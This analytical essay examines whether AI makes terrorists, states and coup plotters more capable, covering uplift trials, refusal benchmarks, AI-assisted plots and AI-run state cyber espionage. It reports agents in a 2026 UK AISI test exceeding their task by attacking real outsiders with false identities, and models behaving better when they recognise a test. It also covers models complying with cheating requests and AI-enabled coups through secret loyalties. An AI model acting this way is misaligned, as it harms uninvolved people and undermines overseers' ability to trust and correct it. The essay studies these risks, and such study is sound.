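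Forecasters also doubt that a novice's success in the laboratory translates directly into danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. If novices' lack of skill were all that prevented such outbreaks, we might expect one to be five times as likely. The smaller increase makes sense if novices account for only part of the risk, or if unwillingness, the need for secrecy and the rest of the work would still stop most of them.

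### Experts are a different experiment

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers state which AI system they tested, on whom and against what alternative, instead of calling their work an "uplift study". Hong and colleagues compared novices with AI to novices with the internet. A state laboratory differs in both the people and the alternative to AI, because it already has experienced staff, private records and years to practise.

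Experts who already succeed most of the time have less room to improve, but even a small gain could matter if they are attempting something far more harmful.

Experts may also gain more than novices from the same advice, because they can ask better questions, notice mistakes and carry out suggestions that a novice wouldn't understand. In OpenAI's early test, AI raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. A weak result among novices doesn't imply an even weaker effect on experts.

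*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that AI may help experts in neighbouring fields fill gaps in their knowledge. A secret group that lacks one skill could then learn the part that can be put into words without recruiting a stranger. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the skill must be learned through practice, which can't be determined from trials with novices.

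AI might also let experts attempt things they couldn't do before. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes this as raising the ceiling, because expert users can work through far more designs than they could by hand. If each design independently had a 5 percent chance of working, trying twenty would give a 64 percent chance of at least one success. A study of whether people can complete a known task would not measure this gain. The gain would be smaller if every design needed weeks of laboratory work, because that work would limit how quickly experts could test designs.

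METR notes that trials with expert teams will be much harder to run. Researchers would have to recruit the teams, decide what counts as success in new work and keep the research from becoming dangerous. States are even harder to study, because no government will let outsiders run a randomised trial on a secret weapons programme. For evidence about the most skilled attackers, we may have to rely on history and on legitimate laboratories that use AI.

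In 2026, scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built a laboratory system in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. A person who requests an experiment this way needs much less practical skill. But Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people built the laboratory, kept it supplied and repaired some of its failures. He adds that the research doesn't establish that novices could use such a system for dangerous work.

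Automation of this kind mostly moves the need for tacit knowledge from the user to the people who build and run the laboratory. Those people could ask what an experiment is for and refuse to run it. An attacker with its own automated laboratory would avoid this scrutiny, but it would need the skill to build and maintain one. A state could probably do this. It could also use AI to keep better records of what its teams had learned, which might preserve some communal knowledge when people leave. AI would help less in a programme whose managers punish honest reports or forbid teams to talk to one another.

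### Skill that people carry home from war

Armed groups have usually acquired tacit knowledge from people who already had it. Wars are good places to find them, because fighters practise under real conditions and learn quickly from their mistakes. Kempkey and colleagues argue that people in conflict zones learn how to use a capability in practice, and that openly available AI can't provide this understanding.

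Kempkey and colleagues point to Mexican drug cartels, whose drone attacks rose from five in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, then 260 in the first half of 2023. People linked to the cartels have reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to get drone training. These reports came after the rise, as the researchers acknowledge, so training in Ukraine is a poor explanation for it. The cartels may have learned from one another or from their own attempts. Still, the figures show how fast a practical skill can spread among organisations with money and many chances to practise.

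They find that human skill has spread from warzones so far, but AI knowledge has not. They think such transfers are likely to make catastrophic terrorist attempts more successful in the near term, and highly likely to do so as AI advances. They don't expect more attempts as a result. A veteran's experience can make an attack more competent without giving anyone a new reason to carry it out.

Research on foreign fighters supports both parts of that judgement. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2013), Thomas Hegghammer estimated that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad came back to take part in attacks at home. Those who did were more effective than plotters without such experience. The data were tentative, and people who seek out a war may have been more capable or committed from the start, so combat experience may not fully explain the difference.

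AI could make a returning veteran more useful by supplying technical information that combat didn't teach. It could also reduce the need for veterans in jobs where good advice and a little practice are enough. But a group that needs someone with experience under fire still has to find one, and most people who gained that experience abroad never used it in an attack at home. Some died or went to prison. Others had gone to fight in a particular war and didn't want to attack their home country.

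## Would AI agents do what human accomplices refuse to do?

An experienced fighter or scientist is useful to an attacker only while willing to help. Anyone who takes part in a crime can refuse an order, work slowly or go to the police, and a large crime usually gives many people the chance. AI agents could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs. The argument that this is dangerous runs as follows:

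1. Large crimes have needed many people.
2. Some of those people refuse, delay or inform, which stops some crimes and makes others smaller.
3. AI agents could do part of the work.
4. Agents would refuse, delay or inform less often than the people they replaced.
5. The few who want the crime would therefore face a weaker check from everyone else.

Much of the uncertainty is about whether agents would refuse less often than human accomplices do. If they refused as often, replacing people with agents would not weaken this check on attackers.

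### Coups without soldiers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They think that once AI is better than people at most work, a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy. A head of government or military commander could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that armies and governments later adopt. A few people with exclusive access to the best AI could use it for strategy, persuasion, weapons development and cyberattacks until they were strong enough to take over.

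Replacing soldiers with AI agents matters because soldiers sometimes refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners tried to seize power and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could slowly lose influence over their institutions, describes two ways security forces restrain a government, and automation would weaken both. Security forces can refuse particular orders, and they may overthrow a government that badly mistreats the people they come from, or let somebody else do so.

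People have never reliably refused to take part, since many governments have found plenty of people willing to carry out massacres. But a leader who can't tell in advance who will obey has a reason not to order one. AI systems that the leader had tested could remove some of that doubt, even in a country where most soldiers would have obeyed.

Terrorism and sabotage are only partly like a coup. A coup needs thousands of people to obey and keep obeying after the first day, so they have many chances to stop it by refusing. Most terrorist attacks need far fewer people, and someone acting alone has no accomplices for AI to replace. Coup leaders might also start with control of a government, an army or an AI company, while terrorists have to use whatever AI they can get.

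A closer parallel is a state's secret weapons programme, which may employ thousands of people for years. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed much of the programme's work. A programme that replaced some of its scientists with AI agents would have fewer potential defectors, though the people it still needed for hands-on work would know what they were making.

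AI agents can't yet arrest a minister or guard a bridge. But large crimes also involve a lot of office work, such as keeping records, moving money and watching people, so AI could replace reluctant officials well before it could replace reluctant soldiers. Davidson and colleagues are considering later systems, including fully autonomous military robots.

### Asking a machine to cheat

The best experimental evidence on refusal concerns cheating for small sums. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on what people ask machines to do and whether machines and people carry out other people's requests.

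In the first, 597 people had to report ten die rolls that nobody else could see. They earned one cent for each point reported, so they earned the most by claiming a six every time. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others had to leave the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
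| Told the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The dial let people profit from cheating without telling the machine to lie. In a second experiment, with 801 people, those offered a machine could also choose to report the rolls themselves. About half used the machine, and their honesty followed nearly the same pattern as in the first experiment.

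The results were less alarming when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as most people now do with AI. When 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and an AI agent, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two. In a similar experiment, people earned money and then had an agent declare it for a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted AI agents to declare 82.9 percent of the income and human agents 85.0 percent. So there is little sign that people make much worse requests of a machine than of a person.

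Human and AI agents differed far more. The researchers offered human agents a bonus for following instructions, but only 42 percent complied when told to cheat as much as possible on the die rolls, compared with 93 percent for GPT-4, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. On taxes, 26 percent of people complied, compared with 61 percent for GPT-4. Three other models also complied more often than people did.

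The gap widens if a plan needs several accomplices. Suppose a fraud needs five people, each with an independent 42 percent chance of complying. All five will comply only about 1 percent of the time (0.42⁵). For five AI agents with a 93 percent chance each, the figure is about 70 percent. But copies of one model aren't independent. If one complies, the others probably will too, so the true figure could be as high as 93 percent. An organiser could try to replace the people who refused, but they would still know about the fraud.

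Köbis and colleagues also tried adding messages against cheating to the models' instructions. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed after the user's own instructions, was most effective. General appeals to fairness and integrity were less effective. This is discouraging because a developer can't write a separate ban for every possible crime.

These experiments didn't test whether people would hurt anyone. The stakes in the die-roll game were a few cents, and the only victim of the tax game was a charity that received slightly less. People would probably refuse much more often if they were ordered to kill, though not always. In one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the early 1960s, 26 of 40 people kept giving what they thought were dangerous electric shocks. They did so because a scientist told them to, and few terrorist recruiters have that kind of authority over a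 stranger.

Models will probably refuse violence more often too, since developers try much harder to prevent help with bombs than help with misreported die rolls. The two games weakly support this, as both people and GPT-4 complied less often with tax evasion, which is more recognisably wrong than misreporting a die roll. But GPT-4 was more than twice as likely as people to comply in each game. We can't assume this ratio would hold for violence, because there were only two games and both involved minor dishonesty.

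The models in these experiments are also old, so their exact compliance rates no longer matter much. The reason they differed from people probably still applies. Many people gave up a bonus because they didn't want to cheat for somebody else. A model refuses only if its training or instructions lead it to, so whether it refuses depends heavily on its developer.

### How often do models refuse to help terrorists?

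*Guardrails Under Test*, an article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, distinguishes what a model can do from its disposition, meaning what it will agree to do and for whom. The article explains that the developer of a closed model, which people can reach only through the developer's own service, can see who uses it for what, and can restrict or withdraw it. The developer can do none of this once people are running an open-weight model on their own computers.

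Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports the first results of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which a British non-profit released on 1 July 2026. The testers put almost 2,500 requests based on real terrorist uses to 27 models. The models fully refused 57 percent of the requests. In another 15 percent of cases, the reply opened with a refusal but then supplied the content anyway. Around a third of all replies gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find.

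That is a poor result, but 23 of the 27 models were open-weight, so the averages are weak evidence about the closed models that many people use. The best performers included a closed model, Anthropic's Claude, and an open-weight one, Falcon3 from Abu Dhabi. Tech Against Terrorism also hopes to work with developers on safeguards, which gives it an interest in showing that the problem is serious. But it considers its figures a lower bound because the testers asked only single questions, in English.

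An attacker needs only one capable model that complies, so the average refusal rate may matter less than the rate for the most permissive capable model. Two models in the test, whose safety training had been deliberately removed, complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

Nobody has put the benchmark's requests to randomly chosen people, but surely far fewer than 43 percent would fail to refuse. Some of those who refused would also tell the police, as some employees reported the fake recruiter in MITRE's experiment. When a model refuses, the conversation may end there unless the company running the model notices the request and acts.

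In one respect, though, a model that refuses dependably is a stronger check than people. A plotter who asks enough soldiers or scientists may eventually find a willing one, but copies of the same model share their training, so one good decision by a developer can affect millions of conversations.

Davidson and colleagues want to use this advantage against coups. They recommend that developers enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share access to the best ones among several parties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's model doesn't affect all those systems at once.

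These measures restrain people who depend on somebody else's AI. A state that trains its own models can decide what they refuse, and so can the head of an AI company if nobody inside the company can object. For the most sophisticated attackers, the important refusals may therefore still come from people, specifically the engineers asked to build a model that would obey any order.

### Harm that nobody ordered

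An accomplice can also disobey by doing more than they were told to. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions that agents took in 10 of the 122 runs, aimed at real people and organisations outside the exercise. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used false identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

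Nobody had told the agents to deceive people. AISI believes they were trying to complete the task, which was hard, and faulty instructions in some runs made it look impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the model's 43 runs were affected, about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in a single run out of 35, and the remaining five models took none. AISI had deliberately given all the agents internet access and switched off safeguards that ordinary users can't switch off, so these are not rates for normal use.

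At first AISI couldn't tell whether Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation and gradually added evidence that the software project belonged to a real person with no part in the exercise. With more evidence, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But it still attacked in every run they observed, even after 16 such additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

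Järviniemi and colleagues found the same inconsistency in other models. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, the models described the attack as harmful. When the models attacked, they considered the possible harm in only 11 to 57 percent of runs, depending on the model.

This makes refusal rates less reassuring. The terrorism benchmark measured replies to single questions, but these models behaved much worse during a long task than their answers to questions would suggest. A model that recognises a harmful plan when somebody describes it may still carry out parts of that plan while working towards a goal.

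Attackers would have to worry about this conduct too. An agent working for a violent group might harm people the group wanted to spare, and one working for a state might do enough damage to provoke retaliation. An agent's conduct could also expose the operation. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and AISI discovered the incident because its security team noticed unusual data leaving the test system.

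If an attacker's agents exceeded their orders in 21 percent of operations, as Mythos 5 did in this exercise, the chance of it happening at least once in three operations would be about even (1 − 0.79³ = 0.51). The true rate for other kinds of work could be far lower. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models entered outside organisations' systems during tests. The models had been wrongly told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as severe, but only 9.2 million had enough signs of internet access to need a closer look. Dividing four by 481 million would therefore greatly understate how often agents do this when they have the opportunity.

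Leaders of violent groups already face a principal-agent problem with members who want more violence than is useful. An AI agent has no grudges to settle, but it may pursue its goal further than the leader intended, and the leader may find out only afterwards. Both problems should matter least to groups that don't care whom they hurt.

### Will agents stay unreliable?

Agents' ordinary mistakes are unlikely to hold attackers back for long. Suppose a job has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will finish 36 percent of such jobs (0.98⁵⁰), while one that is right 99.9 percent of the time will finish 95 percent. Companies that sell agents want to make this improvement for their customers, and attackers who get hold of the same agents will benefit too.

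It is less clear whether agents will also learn to stay within their orders. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 did not attack in AISI's recreations of the July incident. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this was partly because the model more often recognised that it might be in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the improvement in newer models comes from better training rather than awareness of being tested.

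The dispute also matters to attackers, because if models behave well mainly when they recognise a test, an attacker who rehearses an operation could be misled as badly as a safety researcher. A small cell would also find it hard to rehearse realistically without exposing itself.

If better training explains the improvement, the effect on attackers depends on what the training teaches. Developers want agents that keep to the user's instructions but refuse to cause serious harm, which would make them poor accomplices. An agent that kept to its instructions and never refused would be a better accomplice than today's models, and a state could train one for itself. Someone might also remove an open-weight model's refusals while keeping most of its reliability, although *Guardrails Under Test* notes that this can make a model perform worse.

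A leader who relied entirely on agents would also run the risk that they had aims of their own and took power for themselves. A comment under the *AI-enabled coups* post on LessWrong, a discussion site, argues that a person who used AI to seize power would have to trust it and couldn't easily use other people to control it. This is a good reason for a cautious leader not to attempt such a coup, but it doesn't protect anyone from a leader who wrongly trusts the AI.

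Attackers don't need perfect accomplices. Russia has kept using human recruits who bungle some of their harder jobs, because it loses little when they fail. A cell that expects only one chance, or a state planning an operation that could start a war, would need far more confidence in its agents.

People can catch some of an agent's mistakes by checking its work, but this takes skill and time. A state service can assign experts to supervise its agents and test them at length in private, so unreliable agents should hinder it less than they would a beginner. But those experts would need to know enough about the operation to judge the agents' work, and any of them could refuse to continue or tell an outsider.

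## What have plots and operations that used AI shown so far?

Terrorists, criminals and government hackers have used AI for several years, so there are now real cases to compare with these predictions. In most of the known terrorism cases, someone who already wanted to attack asked an AI assistant for help. Government hackers have gone further by letting AI agents do much of the work.

### Plots and attacks since 2025

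The number of known plots and attacks that people used AI to plan rose noticeably in 2025, according to Broekaert and Webber's *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (2025). They keep a database of these cases and found more plotters turning to freely available products. DW lists the United States, Canada, Israel, Finland, France and Austria among the countries with cases. The cases include both deadly attacks and foiled plots.

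An increase in plots involving AI doesn't necessarily mean more danger. If there are 100 plots every year and the share of plotters who use AI rises from 5 to 50 percent, the number of plots involving AI rises tenfold, even if AI helps none of them. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, expected something like this because many people now ask a chatbot what they would once have typed into a search engine.

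It is therefore more useful to ask whether AI changed what happened. The first three cases below come from Wells, and the fourth comes from *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

| Case | Reported use of AI | Did AI change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion in Las Vegas, January 2025 | Planning | Probably not much. The attacker was a special forces soldier, and nobody else died |
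| School stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | A manifesto and preparation | No sign of it. A stabbing needs little technical help |
| Device thrown onto subway tracks in New York, June 2025 | Help with the device | Unknown. The claim comes from the suspect |
| Bombing in Delhi, November 2025 | Preparation, according to Indian investigators | Unknown. The accused allegedly used YouTube as well |

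Wells concluded that none of the three public cases he examined involved an ability that would have been hard to get without AI. He also doubted whether at least two of them were terrorism.

The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) reports a more alarming conclusion from MEMRI, an American group that monitors extremist media. MEMRI collected three years of examples of Islamic State, al-Qaeda, Hezbollah and others experimenting with AI. But in one of its prominent cases, the New Orleans attack of January 2025, a man killed 14 people by driving a truck into a crowd, a method other attackers had used many times without AI.

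GNET discusses several of these cases, along with the bombing of a clinic in Palm Springs, and asks whether ordinary chatbots can shape a person's grievances and intentions even when no extremist is directing them. If they can, AI might have mattered most in cases where it gave the attacker no technical help, and looking only for such help would miss its influence. To establish this, investigators would need to know whether the person would have wanted to attack without the chatbot, which they can rarely find out.

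In an October 2026 speech, McCallum, the head of Britain's security service, MI5, said it too had caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods, Al-Monitor reports. AI evidently didn't keep these people hidden, but we can't tell from his statement whether it made them more capable. McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, according to *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026).

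### Has adoption been slow?

In September 2025 Wells described terrorists' use of AI as slow and experimental. Islamic State's Afghan branch attracted a lot of attention in 2024 with news bulletins read by an AI-generated presenter, but such bulletins didn't become standard practice. Only about 2 percent of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities in the first five months of 2025 contained AI-generated content.

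Organised criminals adopted AI much faster than terrorists did. They used it to improve fraud, produce fake identity documents and lower the skill that cybercrime requires. Wells compares the two groups to test common explanations for terrorists' slowness. A lack of money or skill is a poor explanation, because many AI tools are free and easy to use. Old-fashioned hierarchies don't explain it well either, since long-established criminal groups have them too.

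A simpler reason is that terrorists already have methods that work. CSIS notes that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. A terrorist group whose new weapon fails may lose members and expose its network. Fraudsters, by contrast, can try something thousands of times and keep using whatever makes money.

A study published in July 2026 found that Boko Haram's two main factions in north-east Nigeria, one of them the West African branch of Islamic State, used AI for weapons support, tactical planning, security and reviews after missions. The Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the factions, and HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises her findings. Her findings contradict the claim that adoption has been slow everywhere. Juelich told AFP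 that both factions had dedicated units and organised training in how to use chatbots, as eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports.

According to ADF Magazine, the people she interviewed included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024. So Boko Haram was using AI routinely before Wells wrote that adoption was slow. Wells relied on public cases, which come mostly from countries where police investigate attacks and journalists report the trials. Court records could therefore leave out an insurgent group that uses AI every day in the countryside around Lake Chad.

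It is harder to tell how much Boko Haram gained. One former fighter says in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy". But The Decoder reports that when one faction used AI to help its fighters copy a film stunt, eighteen died in training and eight managed it.

Former fighters are good witnesses to what their group did, but they can't easily say what would have happened without AI. They may credit a chatbot with an improvement that came from years of fighting. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that Juelich acknowledges the limits of her research, and that AI may so far be helping such groups only to plan attacks and solve technical problems.

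Her study is still more relevant to sophisticated attackers than the cases of people acting alone are. Boko Haram had experienced fighters, weapons and places to practise, so it could test advice and throw out what didn't work. It also had enough people to assign some of them to learn to use AI. An isolated plotter lacks these advantages, which suggests that large groups may benefit first even if chatbots are equally available to everyone.

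### What can a lack of visible effect prove?

CSIS expects change to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with less skilled attackers becoming modestly more competent. AI can organise information and suggest solutions, but it doesn't supply trust, experience or an organisation. CSIS is more worried about propaganda, fraud and recruitment than about spectacular attacks.

Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, expects larger effects. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, he argues that AI companies focus too much on weapons of mass destruction when terrorists kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing (five dead, by his count) with the Oklahoma City bombing (168 dead), and the San Bernardino attack (14 dead) with the 2015 Paris attacks (130 dead). Brobst attributes these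 differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with.

Differences in manpower and combat experience weaken the comparison between San Bernardino and Paris. A married couple carried out the San Bernardino attack, while Islamic State sent several teams to Paris, including men who had fought in Syria. Better advice would not have given the couple more comrades or combat experience. Small groups carried out both the Boston and Oklahoma City bombings, so knowledge may explain more of the difference between them, but the Oklahoma City bombers also had military training.

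There are too few cases to settle this disagreement. Suppose that 20 percent of plots succeed without AI and that AI raises this to 30 percent, which would be a serious change. Among 20 plots that used AI, we would expect six successes instead of four. But four or fewer would still succeed about 24 percent of the time by chance, and researchers could then easily conclude that AI had made no difference.

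Rare disasters are even harder to rule out. If each of 50 AI-assisted plots had a 5 percent chance of causing mass casualties, there would be an 8 percent chance (0.95⁵⁰) that none did. Fifty plots without mass casualties would therefore be some evidence that the risk was below 5 percent, but they would barely help distinguish a risk of 1 percent from a risk of one in a million.

The evidence also arrives late. The interviews with former Boko Haram members cover models from 2024 or earlier, and Indian investigators filed their charges six months after the Delhi bombing. CREST expects that the full effects of AI on terrorism may take years to observe. By the time researchers have studied a model's effect on terrorism, people may be using something much more capable. Controlled trials of AI help in the laboratory have the same problem, but researchers can repeat those trials with a newer model,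 which they can't do with real attacks.

Hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots by 2025, yet there has been no obvious surge in simple attacks. This is good evidence that the models available by then didn't remove the main limit on such attacks, but weak evidence about AI agents, newer models or attackers who were short of skilled labour.

Predictions of disaster also need to be testable. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might cause mass disruption with a few keystrokes, but nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. An analyst who expects AI to change terrorism can always say that the next model will do it. Brobst's claim is better because researchers can test it. If he is right, attacks by small cells should become deadlier, and fewer of them should fail for technical reasons.

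### What government hackers delegated

The evidence from cyber operations is much clearer. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described operations the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those behind them included suspected state groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* says the cases had ties to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

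One group's methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage. Anthropic's attribution matches public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom Western governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and arms companies. That count is best treated as a minimum, because the group also scanned the systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations.

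The group stole email records from at least eight organisations. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. It was particularly interested in military drones and copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone parts.

Attackers used AI at every stage, from choosing people to deceive to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Across the cyber operations in the report, people still decided whom to attack and reviewed what the agents had stolen. In the Russian operation, they also stepped in to adjust the agents' instructions. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) likewise reports that people often oversaw the work instead of doing it themselves.

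This division of work fits a state's interests. Officials have good reason to keep choosing the targets themselves, because that choice determines the political risk. The work they gave to AI agents used to take up the time of skilled people whom a spy agency has to recruit, vet and trust.

Anthropic says that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state services and individuals. In the cases it describes, single operators and small groups ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. One criminal affiliate stole data belonging to roughly 200 organisations by breaking into a software company they all used, and AI agents did nearly all of the work.

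The method also spread quickly. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected in September 2025. Within a year, every type of attacker Anthropic investigated was using similar methods. Some used free software that organises AI agents for hacking.

Anthropic's report is an imperfect measure of AI's effect. The company chose its most notable cases and says they aren't typical. It can see what hackers did with its models, but it has to estimate what they would have done without them. If the Russian group was Midnight Blizzard, it had been breaking into governments and companies long before AI agents could help. For an attacker like that, AI probably did more to save labour and time than to supply a missing ability.

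These operations also mostly stole information, so we can't infer from them that AI would make sabotage equally easy. But they are the best evidence so far that AI can reduce the number of trusted people a capable attacker needs.

AI is also making state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target, according to Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). A single official or contractor can now automate work that once needed a team of analysts, so a government that wants to watch dissidents needs fewer people who might object or leak the plan. None of the surveillance cases in the report involved Anthropic's most powerful models, so keeping those models from governments would not have prevented them.

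### AI companies as witnesses

All this work left records with Anthropic. Its investigators could list both the organisations the Russian group had reached and those it had only planned to attack. They also found an online name that one of the operators used. Victims of an ordinary cyberattack see only the activity on their own systems, and may not notice it.

A plotter who replaces a human accomplice with a commercial AI system still has a possible witness, the company that runs the system. A frightened accomplice may confess, but accomplices also forget things, lie and protect their friends. The company may have the plotter's exact words and the time of each message. It has no loyalty to the plotter, though it does have a commercial interest in its customers' privacy.

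Conversations with chatbots have become evidence after attacks. In the Delhi case, investigators cited the accused man's use of ChatGPT in the charges. Such records can help prosecutors prove that someone planned an attack, or show that a suspect was merely curious. They can also reveal what a plotter didn't know. But it matters more whether companies can notice a plot in time to prevent the attack.

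Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in each of its cases and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies. The Russian group had stolen a great deal by then. Losing access to Claude didn't put any of its members in prison, and they could switch to another company's model.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, an attacker who had used ChatGPT carried out a mass shooting at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account before the shooting and now faces several lawsuits over its role, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026).

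An American journalist published some of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations that September. The report shocked British Columbia's attorney general (The Canadian Press, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*, 2026). The attorney general then asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that somebody is accountable for what AI does (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). The federal government said the report raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026). The journalist was still trying to get answers from the company.

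British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting, and the company is challenging the order (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)). The documents could help to settle what OpenAI's staff knew and when. The company had found a reason to ban the account, but the ban doesn't establish whether anyone there expected a shooting. The ban and the published conversations also don't prove that ChatGPT made the attack more likely or more deadly.

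The case does show why banning an account is a weak response to a possible attacker. A ban takes away one service, but it doesn't warn the school, the family or the police. It may also stop the company from seeing what the person does next. If the company has seen a believable plan to kill people, it should tell somebody who can act.

### False alarms and privacy

Most people who write to a chatbot about violence are not planning any. They may be writing a novel, studying history or describing thoughts that frighten them. Suppose a service has 500 million users, of whom 500 are planning an attack. A system that catches 90 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others will flag 450 plotters and about 500,000 innocent people.

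Human reviewers could greatly improve this. If they passed on 80 percent of the real plotters and only 0.2 percent of the innocent people, the police would receive about 1,360 names, 360 of them real plotters. That list would be useful, though nearly three quarters of the people on it would be innocent. To produce it, the reviewers would have to read the private conversations of half a million people.

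Brobst wants AI companies to help police and intelligence agencies identify accounts used for illicit activities, even if the conversations don't immediately break the companies' rules. This might expose a careful plotter who never asks for anything forbidden. But it would also give the authorities access to many lawful conversations, and people with violent thoughts might stop looking for help if they expected the police to read what they wrote.

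CSIS warns that false positives could make innocent people terrorism suspects and that officials may trust a computer's judgement too readily. It recommends independent audits, judicial review and established channels for companies and governments to share information. A narrow duty to report specific and believable threats, after a person has reviewed them, seems a better starting point than general access to accounts. Even a narrow duty would be dangerous in a country that treats peaceful opposition as terrorism. Anthropic's report includes surveillance systems built to identify dissidents, and a government that runs such a system would welcome an AI company's help.

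### Models that leave no company records

None of this works for an open-weight model run on someone's own computer. In May 2026, one popular website hosted 368,944 text-generating models that anyone could download, according to CSIS. Many are presumably small, or close copies of others, but an attacker needs only one good model. Police may still find records on a computer they seize, but they would have to suspect its owner first.

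Open-weight models also distort the record of past cases. Researchers learn about AI use mainly from people who were arrested, company reports and former members of armed groups. If careful attackers run open-weight models privately and careless ones use commercial chatbots, the known cases will make attackers who use AI look less competent than they are. A successful attack may also appear to have involved no AI because nobody found evidence of its use.

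Yet the Russian espionage group used an American company's models, even though it presumably had the skill to run an open-weight model and had far more reason than most criminals to avoid American investigators. The most likely explanation is that Claude was better or more convenient, and the group thought this was worth the risk of discovery. As open-weight models improve, sophisticated attackers will have less reason to take that risk.
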